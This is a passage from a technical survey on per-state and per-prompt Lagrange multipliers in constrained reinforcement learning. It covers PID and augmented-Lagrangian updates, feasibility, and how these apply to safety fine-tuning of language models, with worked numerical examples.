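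They tested this version on four control tasks, starting only from feasible states, and it never violated the constraint. SAC with a global multiplier also had no violations in three of the tasks, but in the fourth, flying a quadrotor, it violated the constraint in 8.9% of episodes. CPO violated it in every lane-keeping episode. In four harder navigation tasks, violations were near zero. None of the baselines had a multiplier network, so the results don't show whether this method is better than FAC.

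Constrained methods such as CPO switch to minimizing cost when they can't find an update that meets the limit. Yang and colleagues object that these methods then ignore reward everywhere until the policy satisfies the constraint, which makes training slow and the policy overcautious. Their rule ignores reward only outside the current feasible region.

### Learning from recorded data

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, apply a similar rule when the algorithm can only learn from recorded actions. They first estimate $V_h^*(s)$, the lowest reachability value that any policy could achieve from each state using actions like those in the data. The estimate $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity after a given first action. The policy then imitates the recorded actions with weights

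$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp(\alpha_1A_r^*(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h^*(s)\le0 \text{ and } Q_h^*(s,a)\le 0,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } V_h^*(s)\le0 \text{ and } Q_h^*(s,a)> 0,\\[2pt] \exp(-\alpha_2A_h^*(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h^*(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

$A_r^*$ is an action's advantage in reward, $A_h^*$ is its disadvantage in safety, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how selective the imitation is. In feasible states, the policy copies rewarding actions and excludes any that would make a later violation unavoidable. In infeasible states, it copies the actions that lead to the smallest violations. The policy is a diffusion model trained with this weighted imitation, and it generates actions by gradually removing noise.

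Of the seven methods tested, only this one kept costs under the limit on all 26 tasks. It often earned less reward than the unsafe methods. On the eight tasks in one simulator, its normalized reward averaged 0.39, compared with 0.72 for plain imitation, whose costs averaged more than 10 times the limit.

Zheng and colleagues also tried giving infeasible states zero weight, so that the policy learned nothing from them. Costs rose on all six tasks tested and exceeded the limit on five. On one task, the cost rose from 0.26 to 4.61 times the limit. A robot that enters an infeasible state has to get back out, and this policy had not been trained to do that.

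In a separate test that used the cost value instead of the reachability value, estimation errors made the infeasible region much too large, and the normalized reward in one driving task fell from 0.73 to −0.33.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) also define the feasible set through the largest violation on a trajectory. *FAITH* (2026) uses the same definition for systems with unknown dynamics and likewise treats feasible and infeasible starting states differently. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines feasibility for state-action pairs, because an action taken from a feasible state can still be unsafe.

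### When a prompt is feasible

In some of the car's states, physics prevents any policy from meeting the limit, but a language model can nearly always meet it by refusing. The conclusions about prompts here are derived, not experimental results.

Suppose a refusal to prompt $x$ has a cost below the limit $d$, and the reference model produces it with positive probability. If the policy can respond to each prompt independently, increasing the multiplier shifts probability toward the lowest-cost responses. The average cost falls below $d$ at some finite multiplier, so the prompt is feasible.

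The prompt's dual function also limits how large that multiplier can be. Keeping only the refusal's term in $Z_x(\lambda)$ gives

$$\phi_x(\lambda)\ge R_0+\beta\log p_0+\lambda(d-C_0).$$

The minimum of $\phi_x$ is no greater than $\phi_x(0)$, which is at most the highest reward $R_{\max}$ for any response to $x$. Therefore

$$\lambda^*(x)\le\frac{R_{\max}-R_0+\beta\log(1/p_0)}{d-C_0}.$$

For prompt B in the earlier example, the bound is 2.7 and the true multiplier is 1. If B's refusal had a probability of 0.001 and scored only 0.1 below the limit, the bound would be 89. The bound is a better cut-off than a fixed value of 2 because it accounts for how likely the refusal is and how far it scores below the limit.

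The cost of a refusal has to be strictly below the limit. If refusals have a cost of exactly 0, as they do under a rectified penalty, and the limit is also 0, any remaining chance of an unsafe answer keeps the average cost above the limit. The multiplier then grows forever, though only logarithmically with the number of updates. A small positive limit prevents this.

### Why a prompt can look infeasible

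A prompt's multiplier may keep growing because the cost model penalizes refusals. The model might penalize a refusal for repeating the harmful request, or it might correctly score a curt refusal to someone in distress as harmful.

The threshold may also be too strict. A refusal that scores −1 is safe by the cost model's convention, but it doesn't meet the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in later rounds. If no response to the prompt scores −3 or lower, the prompt is infeasible.

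Shared weights are a subtler cause of infeasibility, and only when limits conflict. If refusals meet the limit on every prompt and the network can learn to refuse everything, some policy meets all the limits. Shared weights can still make the necessary multiplier very large, as in the earlier case where the model can't tell A from B. But if the developer requires that model to answer A at least 80% of the time and B at most 5% of the time, no policy can do both, so both multipliers diverge.

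A few checks help to separate these causes:

1. Write about ten varied refusals and score them. If none is below the limit, the problem is the cost model or the threshold.
2. Sample about 128 responses from the reference model. If none is below the limit although the written refusals are, training may never encounter a safe response to reinforce. Supervised training on refusals should help.
3. Train a copy of the model to minimize cost on that prompt alone. If it meets the limit there but not in the full run, the cause is probably shared weights, slow learning or noise in the multiplier.

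For the first check, the signed cost score is more informative than its positive part, for the same reason that the reachability value worked better for robots.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose a prompt has a harmful answer with reward 2 and cost 3, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost 0.5. The reference model gives each half the time, $\beta=1$, and the cost limit is 0. Both costs exceed the limit, so the prompt is infeasible. The table gives the exact optimum for each remedy if the policy can treat this prompt separately from the others.

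| Remedy | Multiplier | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grows without bound | Approach 0% |
| Cap the multiplier at 2 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Relax the limit to 0.6 | 2.1 | 4% |
| Correct the refusal's score to −1 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Drop the limit but keep the reward | 0 | 88% |
| Remove the prompt from training | None | 50% |
| Minimize cost alone, with weight 2 | None | 0.7% |

Capping the multiplier is the simplest remedy, and it protects the rest of the batch. But a single cap weakens the limit on feasible prompts that need a larger multiplier. The earlier prompt, for example, needed a multiplier of 4.9. With a cap of 2, the policy would answer that prompt 50% of the time, when the limit allows 5%.

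Relaxing the threshold keeps the multiplier meaningful but gives up a uniform safety standard. Relaxing it for every prompt reduces safety even where the original limit was achievable. Hounie and colleagues use learned allowances that relax it only where needed, but these add another parameter to tune.

Relabeling is the right remedy if the refusal's score is wrong, though it takes human effort and may require retraining the cost model. In the example, relabeling raises the share of harmful answers to 25% because of safety compensation within the prompt. Penalizing only the positive part of the cost, with a limit of 0.05, would reduce the share to 1.7%.

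If the prompt is removed, the model's response to it depends on what the model happens to learn from other prompts. The zero-weight test by Zheng and colleagues provides some evidence that this is risky, but the evidence is limited because single-turn prompts don't lead to one another as robot states do. It is important to remove the prompt from reward training too, because otherwise the model learns to give the harmful answer 88% of the time.

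Minimizing cost alone on the prompt is closest to what the region-based robot methods do, and it allows the fewest harmful answers of any remedy in the table. It removes the training signal for helpfulness, so the model doesn't learn to write a better refusal, such as one that suggests where to find help. The policy may also learn to produce unhelpful text that the cost model happens to score very low, although the KL penalty limits this. The greatest risk is treating a feasible prompt as infeasible. With benign prompt A from the earlier example, this mistake would make the policy answer 27% of the time instead of 88%. A large multiplier alone is therefore not enough reason to switch a prompt to this rule without running the checks first.

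## Keeping a multiplier network from oscillating

Even in a feasible state, a multiplier can keep oscillating around its correct value. Ma and colleagues acknowledged this problem in FAC. A global multiplier has it too, and that simpler case explains half of what goes wrong in a network.

### Why a single multiplier overshoots

In this invented system, the correct multiplier $\lambda$ is 1. Each policy update changes the excess cost $g$ (the average cost minus the limit) by $0.5(1-\lambda)$, so the excess rises while the multiplier is below 1 and falls while it is above 1. Dual ascent then adds $0.5g$ to the multiplier. Both $g$ and $\lambda$ start at zero. The last two columns include a correction described below.

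| Update | Excess, dual ascent | λ, dual ascent | Excess, with correction | λ, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| 9 | −1.02 | 0.91 | −0.06 | 0.97 |
| 12 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Under dual ascent, the multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so the penalty lags behind the violation. By update 6 the excess has almost gone, but the multiplier has reached twice its correct value. The policy therefore keeps getting safer, and by update 9 its cost is far below the limit and it is losing reward for no benefit. The slack then drives the multiplier to zero just as the cost is climbing back to the limit. Four updates later the excess is near 1 again.

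In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe dual ascent as integral control, in which the controller responds only to accumulated error. The multiplier therefore peaks when the excess crosses zero, a quarter of a cycle after the excess peaks. They observed this lag in a simulated four-legged robot and saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

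### Adding the current violation to the penalty

The correction in the table adds the current excess to the running total, so $\lambda=\max(0,\,0.5\sum g+g)$. The penalty now rises as soon as the cost does and falls as soon as the cost does. In continuous time, if the excess changes at rate $b(\lambda^*-\lambda)$ and the multiplier at rate $\alpha g+\beta\dot g$, then

$$\ddot g=-\alpha b\,g-\beta b\,\dot g .$$

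Without the $\beta$ term, this is the equation of a frictionless pendulum. The $\beta$ term adds friction. (Real policy training usually has some friction of its own, from the curvature of the objective.)

Stooke and colleagues also add a term for how fast the cost is rising, which gives a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda=\big(K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)_+ .$$

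Here $\Delta$ is the current excess, $I$ is its running total with negative values clipped to zero, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ recovers dual ascent. The running total is necessary because without it the penalty would vanish as soon as the cost reached the limit. The method assumes that cost falls when the multiplier rises, which *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) states explicitly.

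A developer could also speed up plain dual ascent by raising $K_I$. In the experiments of Stooke and colleagues, this removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding a proportional term instead of raising $K_I$ kept the multiplier fairly steady. In four environments, the proportional term reduced the total violation over training for every $K_I$ below 0.1, averaged over four runs each. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the task they show.

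The right gains depend on the reward scale because the correct multiplier does. If rewards grow tenfold, a controller with the old gains takes much longer to reach the correct multiplier. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training on one task then went almost identically whether rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

### How well PID control holds up

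Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested multiplier updates on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers per task. The best fixed value differed between tasks, and return dropped for values above it. Dual ascent matched the best fixed value on two tasks and earned more return on the other two. This suggests that adapting the multiplier during training can itself help, which is one of the two possible explanations for the advantage Dai and colleagues found over fixed weights. Spoor and colleagues attribute the higher return to the early phase, when the multiplier is still low and the policy learns the task before it learns to be safe. On one of the two tasks with higher return, however, training had not fully converged.

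They then compared dual ascent with a PI controller, which has no derivative term. The table gives the best return achieved within the limit and the share of later time steps that violated it.

| Task | Best return, dual ascent | Best return, PI | Violations, dual ascent | Violations, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | Never met the limit | 47.3% | – |
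| Button | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The PI multiplier was smoother on every task, but the policy was better on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning for each task.

Their comparison is weaker evidence about the proportional term than it seems, because the two controllers ran at very different speeds. The step size for dual ascent was 0.035, while both PI gains were 0.0001. Under their update rules, an excess of 25 would raise the multiplier to 1 in two updates with dual ascent and in about 400 with PI. A controller this slow will look smooth regardless of its proportional term. Its slowness would also explain the failure on Goal, where the fixed multipliers they tried went up to 7.5. They tested only this PI setting and list that as a limitation.

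Other results are also mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain dual ascent, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, PID lowered the mean cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) describes a failure that a proportional term doesn't prevent. If the initial policy is very unsafe, the integral term grows quickly at the start and the policy becomes overcautious. The paper's remedy is to limit this early buildup. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PID with a different control scheme and reports 74% fewer violations in the best case.

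### Spillover between similar states

A small linear example shows how an update meant for one state moves the multiplier of a similar one. Let the multiplier be $\lambda(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a pair of features and $w$ a pair of weights that starts at zero. State 1 has features (1, 0) and exceeds its limit by 2. State 2 has features (0.8, 0.6) and is exactly at its limit. With a step size of 0.1, dual ascent on a table would set the two multipliers to 0.2 and 0. Ascent on the weights gives

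$$w=0.1\,\big[\,2\,(1,0)+0\,(0.8,0.6)\,\big]=(0.2,\;0),$$

so the multipliers become 0.2 and 0.16. State 2 now has a penalty without any violation. The model could have represented the correct values, with weights of (0.2, −0.267), but the ascent step doesn't look for them.

Slack in one state can also lower the multiplier of another. If state 2 were 10 below its limit, the same step would give weights of (−0.6, −0.6) and lower the hazardous state's multiplier to −0.6, or to zero after clipping. This kind of safety compensation could easily happen with language-model cost scores, which reach −10 or lower on benign prompts.

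The spillover contributes to the cycle described earlier. An unwarranted penalty makes the policy too cautious in state 2, which creates slack there. The next updates then lower the multiplier for state 2, and part of that decrease carries over to the multiplier for state 1 while state 1 is still unsafe.

Shared weights alone are enough to distort the ascent step, as they do in this linear example. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the distortion to the network's nonlinearity, which makes it harder to predict but isn't needed to cause it.

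### Forgetting hazards that the policy avoids

When a penalty succeeds, the policy stops visiting the hazard, and the training data contain fewer examples of it. Suppose the weights are (2, 0), so the multipliers are 2 for state 1, the hazard, and 1.6 for state 2. The policy now visits only state 2, where it is 1 below the limit. Each ascent step lowers state 2's multiplier by 0.1 and state 1's by 0.08. After 16 steps, state 2's multiplier is correctly zero, but state 1's has fallen to 0.72. The policy may then return to the hazard, and the network would have to learn the penalty again.

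A large replay buffer slows this forgetting because old visits to the hazard stay in the training data. The buffer in the ALaM experiments holds 2 million steps of a 4-million-step run, compared with 500,000 steps in the original FAC.

### The augmented Lagrangian

ALaM, short for augmented Lagrangian multiplier network, changes both the penalty on the policy and the way the network learns. The penalty comes from the augmented Lagrangian, a method from the late 1960s that adds a quadratic charge for violations. Writing $F(x)=c_\pi(x)-d$ for the excess at $x$, the statewise version is

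$$L_\rho(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[u_\pi(x)\big]-\frac{1}{2\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(\lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\big)_+^2-\lambda(x)^2\Big],$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the quadratic part. Differentiating with respect to the policy shows that the price of cost at $x$ is

$$\big(\lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\big)_+ .$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=5$, an excess of 0.4 immediately raises the effective multiplier to 3. The effective multiplier falls back to 1 when the cost reaches the limit, and to 0 when the cost is 0.2 or more below it. At the optimum, the quadratic penalty adds nothing to the multiplier wherever the limit is active, so it doesn't change the solution.

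Like the PI controller's multiplier, this effective multiplier is a stored multiplier plus a multiple of the current excess. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the two methods produce identical policy updates for equality constraints and converge to the same solutions for inequality constraints such as a cost limit. The proportional gain corresponds to $\rho$. Larger values damp oscillations more but can make the optimization ill-conditioned, requiring very small steps.

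The equivalence holds only if the algorithm updates the multiplier after every policy step. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian when there are many policy steps between multiplier updates. ALaM takes 200 policy steps per multiplier update. A PI controller on that schedule would use a violation measured up to 200 steps earlier, whereas the quadratic term uses the current critic's estimate at every step.

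The term $\rho F(x)$ also helps when the multipliers come from a network, because it is computed from the cost critic and so isn't affected by the multiplier network's spillover and forgetting. The critic is also a network and has its own errors, but it learns from observed costs.

### The ALaM update

SAC-ALaM, the version built on SAC, repeats this cycle:

1. Take 200 policy steps using the price $(\lambda_w(x)+\rho\hat F(x))_+$, where $w$ stands for the weights of the multiplier network. $\hat F(x)$ is the cost critics' estimate of the excess, averaged over five sampled actions.
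2. For the states in a batch of 256, compute the dual target $\max(\lambda_w(x)+\rho\hat F(x),\,0)$.
3. Take five gradient steps to reduce the squared difference between the network's outputs and these targets.
4. Measure the root-mean-square violation $v$. If $v>1/\rho$, multiply $\rho$ by 1.01, up to a maximum of 5.

The multiplier's target equals the effective weight on cost under the updated policy. If the policy is optimal at that weight, storing it as the new multiplier keeps the reward and cost gradients in balance, even after the quadratic term vanishes.

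$\rho$ grows gradually, but not slowly relative to the whole run. Growing from 1 to 5 takes 162 increases, or about 32,000 policy steps if every check triggers an increase. The measure $v$ also counts safe states that still have a positive multiplier, so $\rho$ can rise when penalties are too high as well as when they are too low.

The theory requires zero violations, but the experiments allow an expected discounted cost of 0.1, with the stated aim of avoiding overcautious policies. This tolerance also lets multipliers fall, which they could never do with a non-negative cost and a limit of exactly zero. With $\rho=5$, a multiplier's target can be up to 0.5 below its current value.

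### Whether the regression differs from plain ascent

Regression toward a target sounds quite different from gradient ascent. But where the target is not clipped, the gradient of the squared error is

$$2\big(\lambda_w(x)-\lambda_w(x)-\rho\hat F(x)\big)\nabla_w\lambda_w(x)=-2\rho\,\hat F(x)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(x).$$

A descent step along this gradient is an ordinary dual ascent step with a different step size, and it spills over to other prompts in the same way. Any benefit from the regression must come from clipping or from taking several steps toward a fixed target.

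*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* is inconsistent about whether the target stays fixed. In the theory, the target comes from the previous multiplier. In the practical loss, it comes from the current network, with gradients blocked through the target. The pseudocode evaluates that loss again at each of the five steps, without first storing the targets or keeping a frozen copy of the network. If the algorithm is implemented as printed, the target moves away as fast as the network approaches it. The actual code may well store the targets first.

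The table shows how much this matters in the two-state example, using the same violations, targets of 0.2 and 0, and a fitting step of 0.5 on half the squared error.

| Fitting steps | State 1, frozen target | State 2, frozen target | State 1, recomputed target | State 2, recomputed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

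With a frozen target, the later steps bring state 2's multiplier back toward 0. If the target is recomputed instead, it always equals the multiplier's current value because state 2 has no violation, so nothing corrects the error.

Freezing the target helps only if the fit gets close to it. With a fitting step of 0.1 instead of 0.5, five steps leave the multipliers at 0.07 and 0.05, nearly the same proportions that plain ascent gives. The next cycle then computes its targets from these values, as if the 0.05 were correct. ALaM takes five steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, so its fit may be far from complete. An implementer should store the targets before the inner loop and check that the fitting error falls.

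Clipping also keeps a safe state whose multiplier is already zero from pulling down its neighbors' multipliers, because the state's target is zero however much slack it has. In the earlier case with slack of 10, the clipped update gives state 1 a positive multiplier, whereas plain ascent gave −0.6. The benefit should be smaller in the ALaM experiments, where the slack can't exceed 0.1 if the critic is accurate, than with signed scores from a language-model cost model.

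The regression does not stop forgetting, because it fits only the states in the batch. In the forgetting example, fitting state 2 to a target of zero also leaves state 1 at 0.72. To prevent this, the batch has to include hazardous states that the policy no longer visits.

### What the convergence proof covers

The proof shows that the multipliers converge in a weak sense to an optimal multiplier function, and that any policy the sequence of policies approaches in the same sense is optimal. The multipliers' distance to an optimal multiplier function never increases between updates, so the theoretical algorithm can't cycle the way dual ascent does.

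The proof assumes that each round finds the exact best policy and that the network fits every target exactly. The practical algorithm instead takes 200 policy steps and five fitting steps, so the proof does not cover spillover, which arises only when the fit is inexact.

The proof also assumes that the cost is convex in the policy. This means that if two policies are safe, the policy that averages their actions is safe too. Obstacle avoidance breaks this assumption, since a robot can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths goes into it. Several of the ALaM experiments are obstacle-avoidance tasks.

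When the limit is on average cost, convergence can be proved without the assumption. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, even though the augmented Lagrangian is not concave in the policy. They prove that the final policy converges. Earlier guarantees for primal-dual methods mostly covered a policy chosen at random from those produced during training, any one of which might be unsafe. On a small grid task, their method converged smoothly while a standard primal-dual method oscillated. On larger control tasks, it performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, so convergence theory for this penalty doesn't guarantee better results in practice.

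According to the ALaM paper, extending this approach to separate limits for every state is difficult. Single-turn language-model training is an easier case. With finitely many possible responses to each prompt, the expected cost is linear in their probabilities. The convexity assumption therefore holds if the policy can treat each prompt separately, but it does not hold for the weights of an actual network.

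### Results on simulated robots

The experiments cover eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five random seeds each. The tasks include walking under a speed limit, navigating around obstacles, moving in a circle inside a boundary and pressing buttons. The experiments compare SAC-ALaM with four other Lagrangian methods on the same SAC backbone: a global multiplier (SAC-Lag), a PID controller (SAC-PID), a global multiplier with an augmented Lagrangian (ASAC), and FAC (renamed SAC-LagNet). The other baselines are feasible policy iteration and two on-policy methods.

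*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* reports that SAC-ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. SAC-Lag and SAC-LagNet oscillated strongly. SAC-PID and ASAC oscillated less but often earned less reward. In the harder button tasks, SAC-Lag violated its limits, while SAC-LagNet, SAC-PID and feasible policy iteration became too conservative.

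These results appear only as plots, so readers can see the direction of the differences but not their exact size. The summary plot averages the last 10% of training and rescales each task between its lowest and highest values. A gap in that plot therefore depends on which methods were compared, and it doesn't show whether a method met the limit. A closer comparison of training stability between SAC-ALaM and SAC-LagNet covers two tasks.

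The shared backbone makes this a better test than the original FAC experiments, which compared SAC with on-policy algorithms. But the published settings don't include the PID gains or specify whether SAC-LagNet also updated its multiplier every 200 steps. A network that updates more often, or with a larger effective step, could oscillate for that reason alone.

One ablation replaces the regression with gradient ascent and keeps the quadratic penalty. This version oscillated more and had worse returns and costs, though these results are again shown only in plots. By the calculation above, the algorithm as written would differ from this version only in clipping and in the number and size of its steps. So either the code freezes its targets, or those smaller differences matter more than the regression explanation suggests. No run uses the regression without the quadratic penalty, so we can't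 tell how much each contributes.

### Risk maps

The last set of plots shows the multiplier at different positions and speeds. In the navigation task, SAC-ALaM's multipliers around an obstacle rise with the robot's speed, as one would expect from longer braking distances. Inside the obstacle they fall with speed, because a fast robot leaves sooner. SAC-LagNet's multipliers are high almost everywhere at high speeds. In the circling task, SAC-ALaM's map is symmetric for a stationary robot and shifts to the right when the robot moves right. The maps look sensible even at speeds the robot rarely reached in training.

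They do suggest that SAC-ALaM's network distinguishes states better than SAC-LagNet's. The claim that its multipliers are "well-calibrated" goes further than the evidence, because no plot or table compares them with measured violation rates.

It is also unclear what the multiplier values inside an obstacle mean. A robot there has already incurred a cost of 1, ten times the tolerance, so the state is infeasible and its multiplier depends partly on how long training ran. The cost critic also predicts a lower cost for a robot that leaves sooner, so it might produce much the same map. Plotting the critic's predictions beside the multipliers would show whether the multiplier network adds any information about risk.

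## Estimating and storing a multiplier for each prompt in language-model training

The robots in the FAC and ALaM experiments returned to similar states many times, and their multiplier networks learned from as many as 2 million stored steps. Language-model training repeats each prompt far less often. A run that makes three passes through its prompts updates each prompt's multiplier three times. If a run makes only one pass and updates each multiplier after the policy step, the policy trains on every prompt with that prompt's starting multiplier, which amounts to a fixed penalty.

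Two other differences make the problem easier. The cost model scores each finished response once, so averaging the scores of several responses to a prompt estimates $c_\pi(x)$ directly, without a critic that predicts future cost. The trained policy takes only the prompt as input, so a developer needs multipliers only for the training prompts and can discard them after training, unless the method also uses them to choose responses in deployment.

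### Where to keep the multipliers

The simplest option is a table that stores one multiplier for each training prompt. Another is a small output head, a single layer that computes the multiplier from an existing model's internal representation of the prompt. A separate network, as in FAC, can also compute the multiplier, using its own representation of the prompt. A developer can also use one multiplier for all prompts in a category, such as self-harm or weapons.

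The comparison below assumes 100,000 prompts, three passes and 15 categories (the 14 harm categories of Safe RLHF and one for benign prompts). The head's input is a representation of 4,096 numbers, and the separate network has 1 billion parameters.

| Option | Memory | Visits per multiplier | Spillover | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.4 MB | 3 | None through the multipliers | Need a starting value |
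| Output head | About 16 kB | 3, plus the effect of updates for other prompts | Between prompts with similar representations | Get a multiplier at once |
| Separate network | About 16 GB, including optimizer state | 3, plus the effect of updates for other prompts | Similar, but harder to predict | Get a multiplier at once |
| One per category | 60 bytes | 20,000 on average | Complete within a category | Need only a category label |

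A table of 100,000 multipliers takes 400,000 bytes at 4 bytes each, or 800,000 bytes at double precision, so memory is no reason to prefer a network.

A table of multipliers works best for a fixed set of prompts. A paraphrase gets a separate entry, unrelated to the original prompt's, and a new prompt has no history. Dai and colleagues added prompts between rounds, so a table in their setup would have needed a sensible starting value for each new prompt, such as the average multiplier in its category.

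An output head adds almost no computation if it reads the reference model's representations, because that model already processes every prompt to compute the KL penalty. The head could also read the policy's representations, but these change during training, so the multipliers would drift even when the head isn't updated. The developer should then also stop the head's gradients from reaching the policy, because otherwise training the multipliers would change the policy.

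With category multipliers, the limit applies to each category's average. Safe responses to one self-harm prompt can offset unsafe responses to another, but responses to benign prompts no longer can. Hounie and colleagues cite one method of this kind, Cat-DPO (2026), which sets constraints for separate categories of unsafe content.

### What three noisy visits can establish

As an illustration, suppose the scores of a prompt's responses have a standard deviation of 4, the limit is 0, and the policy generates eight responses each time the prompt is visited. The average of the eight scores has a standard error of $4/\sqrt8=1.41$.

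A prompt with a true mean cost of −0.5 meets the limit and should have a multiplier of zero, but its sample average is above zero 36% of the time. With a step size of 0.1, the upward bias from clipping raises its multiplier by 0.035 on average in the first update. If the policy doesn't react, the average multiplier is about 0.07 after three visits and eventually levels off near 0.13. Because costs vary a lot, a multiplier of 0.07 gives cost about a quarter as much influence as reward if rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

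False alarms are concentrated near the limit. A prompt with a true mean of −5 would look unsafe only about once in 5,000 visits.

Suppose a hazardous prompt exceeds the limit by 1 and needs a multiplier of 1. Three updates raise its multiplier only to 0.3 on average. If each update follows the policy step, the policy trains with multipliers of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the last update comes too late to affect training.

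A step size of one third would bring the multiplier to 1 in three visits, but it would also increase the errors. The hazardous prompt's multiplier would have a standard deviation of about 0.8, ignoring clipping, and the safe prompt's multiplier would average 0.23. No step size avoids this tradeoff, because the three visits provide only 24 responses, and an estimate of the mean cost from 24 responses has a standard error of 0.82. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take 256 responses.

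The quadratic term of the augmented Lagrangian takes effect on the first visit to a prompt, but it depends on the same noisy average. With $\rho=1$ and no stored multiplier, the average penalty per unit of cost is 1.2 for the hazardous prompt and 0.35 for the safe prompt. The first ordinary multiplier update produces penalties in the same ratio, but a tenth as large.

A better estimate needs information from elsewhere. One source is the reference model, whose responses can supply starting multipliers before training. Another source is the prompt's category. Suppose true mean costs within a category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate for one prompt then gives its own eight-response average a weight of

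$$\frac{2^2}{2^2+1.41^2}=\frac23$$

and the category mean a weight of one third. If the category mean is −3 and the prompt's average is +1, the estimate is −0.33, so the prompt is probably safe after all. After three visits to an unchanged policy, its own average would get a weight of 0.86. A table could use such estimates in place of raw averages, with the category weight shrinking as visits accumulate. This is a standard statistical technique, but its use for safety multipliers is only a suggestion here.

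If training already includes a critic for cost, its prediction at the end of the prompt is another smoothed estimate of $c_\pi(x)$. Safe RLHF uses PPO, which has critics, but many newer language-model runs have no critic.

### Multipliers under group-relative training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm scores a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, the response's advantage, tells the policy how strongly to favor or avoid that response. With a multiplier per prompt, the score and the advantage are

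$$S_i=R_i-\lambda(x)\,(C_i-d),\qquad A_i=\frac{(R_i-\bar R)-\lambda(x)\,(C_i-\bar C)}{\sigma_S},$$

where bars denote group means and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Every response in the group answers the same prompt, so they all have the same multiplier. The threshold $d$ cancels. It affects training only through the multiplier update, which must therefore use the raw average cost and not the advantages.

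Dividing by $\sigma_S$ limits the effect of a large multiplier. Suppose reward and cost are uncorrelated within the group, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If each is measured in standard deviations, then as the multiplier rises from 1 to 5 to 50, the weight on cost rises from 0.89 to 0.995 to almost exactly 1, and the weight on reward falls from 0.45 to 0.10 to 0.01. An infeasible prompt whose multiplier has grown very large therefore can't dominate a batch as described for robots, because its group's advantages have the same overall size as any other group's. However, the policy learns almost nothing about reward on that prompt.

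Normalization also means that training no longer optimizes toward the closed-form policy. GRPO divides the score by a different number for each prompt but keeps the KL penalty at a fixed strength, so multipliers solved in advance from the dual function would be only approximately right.

If every response in a group has the same reward and cost, all the advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group, though the multiplier can still rise. If a model responds safely to a prompt 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no safe response to reinforce, whatever the multiplier's value.

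### Standardizing reward and cost separately

A developer can also standardize reward and cost separately within the group and then combine them. The two-prompt example from the derivation of the multipliers shows a side effect of doing this. On benign prompt A, the answer has reward 2 and cost −0.5, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −1. Hazardous prompt B has the same rewards, but its answer has cost +1. The table gives the advantage of answering when half the responses in the group are answers and half are refusals. In the last column, the weights on reward and cost are $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

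| Multiplier | A, no division | B, no division | A, combined first | B, combined first | A and B, standardized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 20 | −4 | −19 | −1 | −1 | −0.90 |

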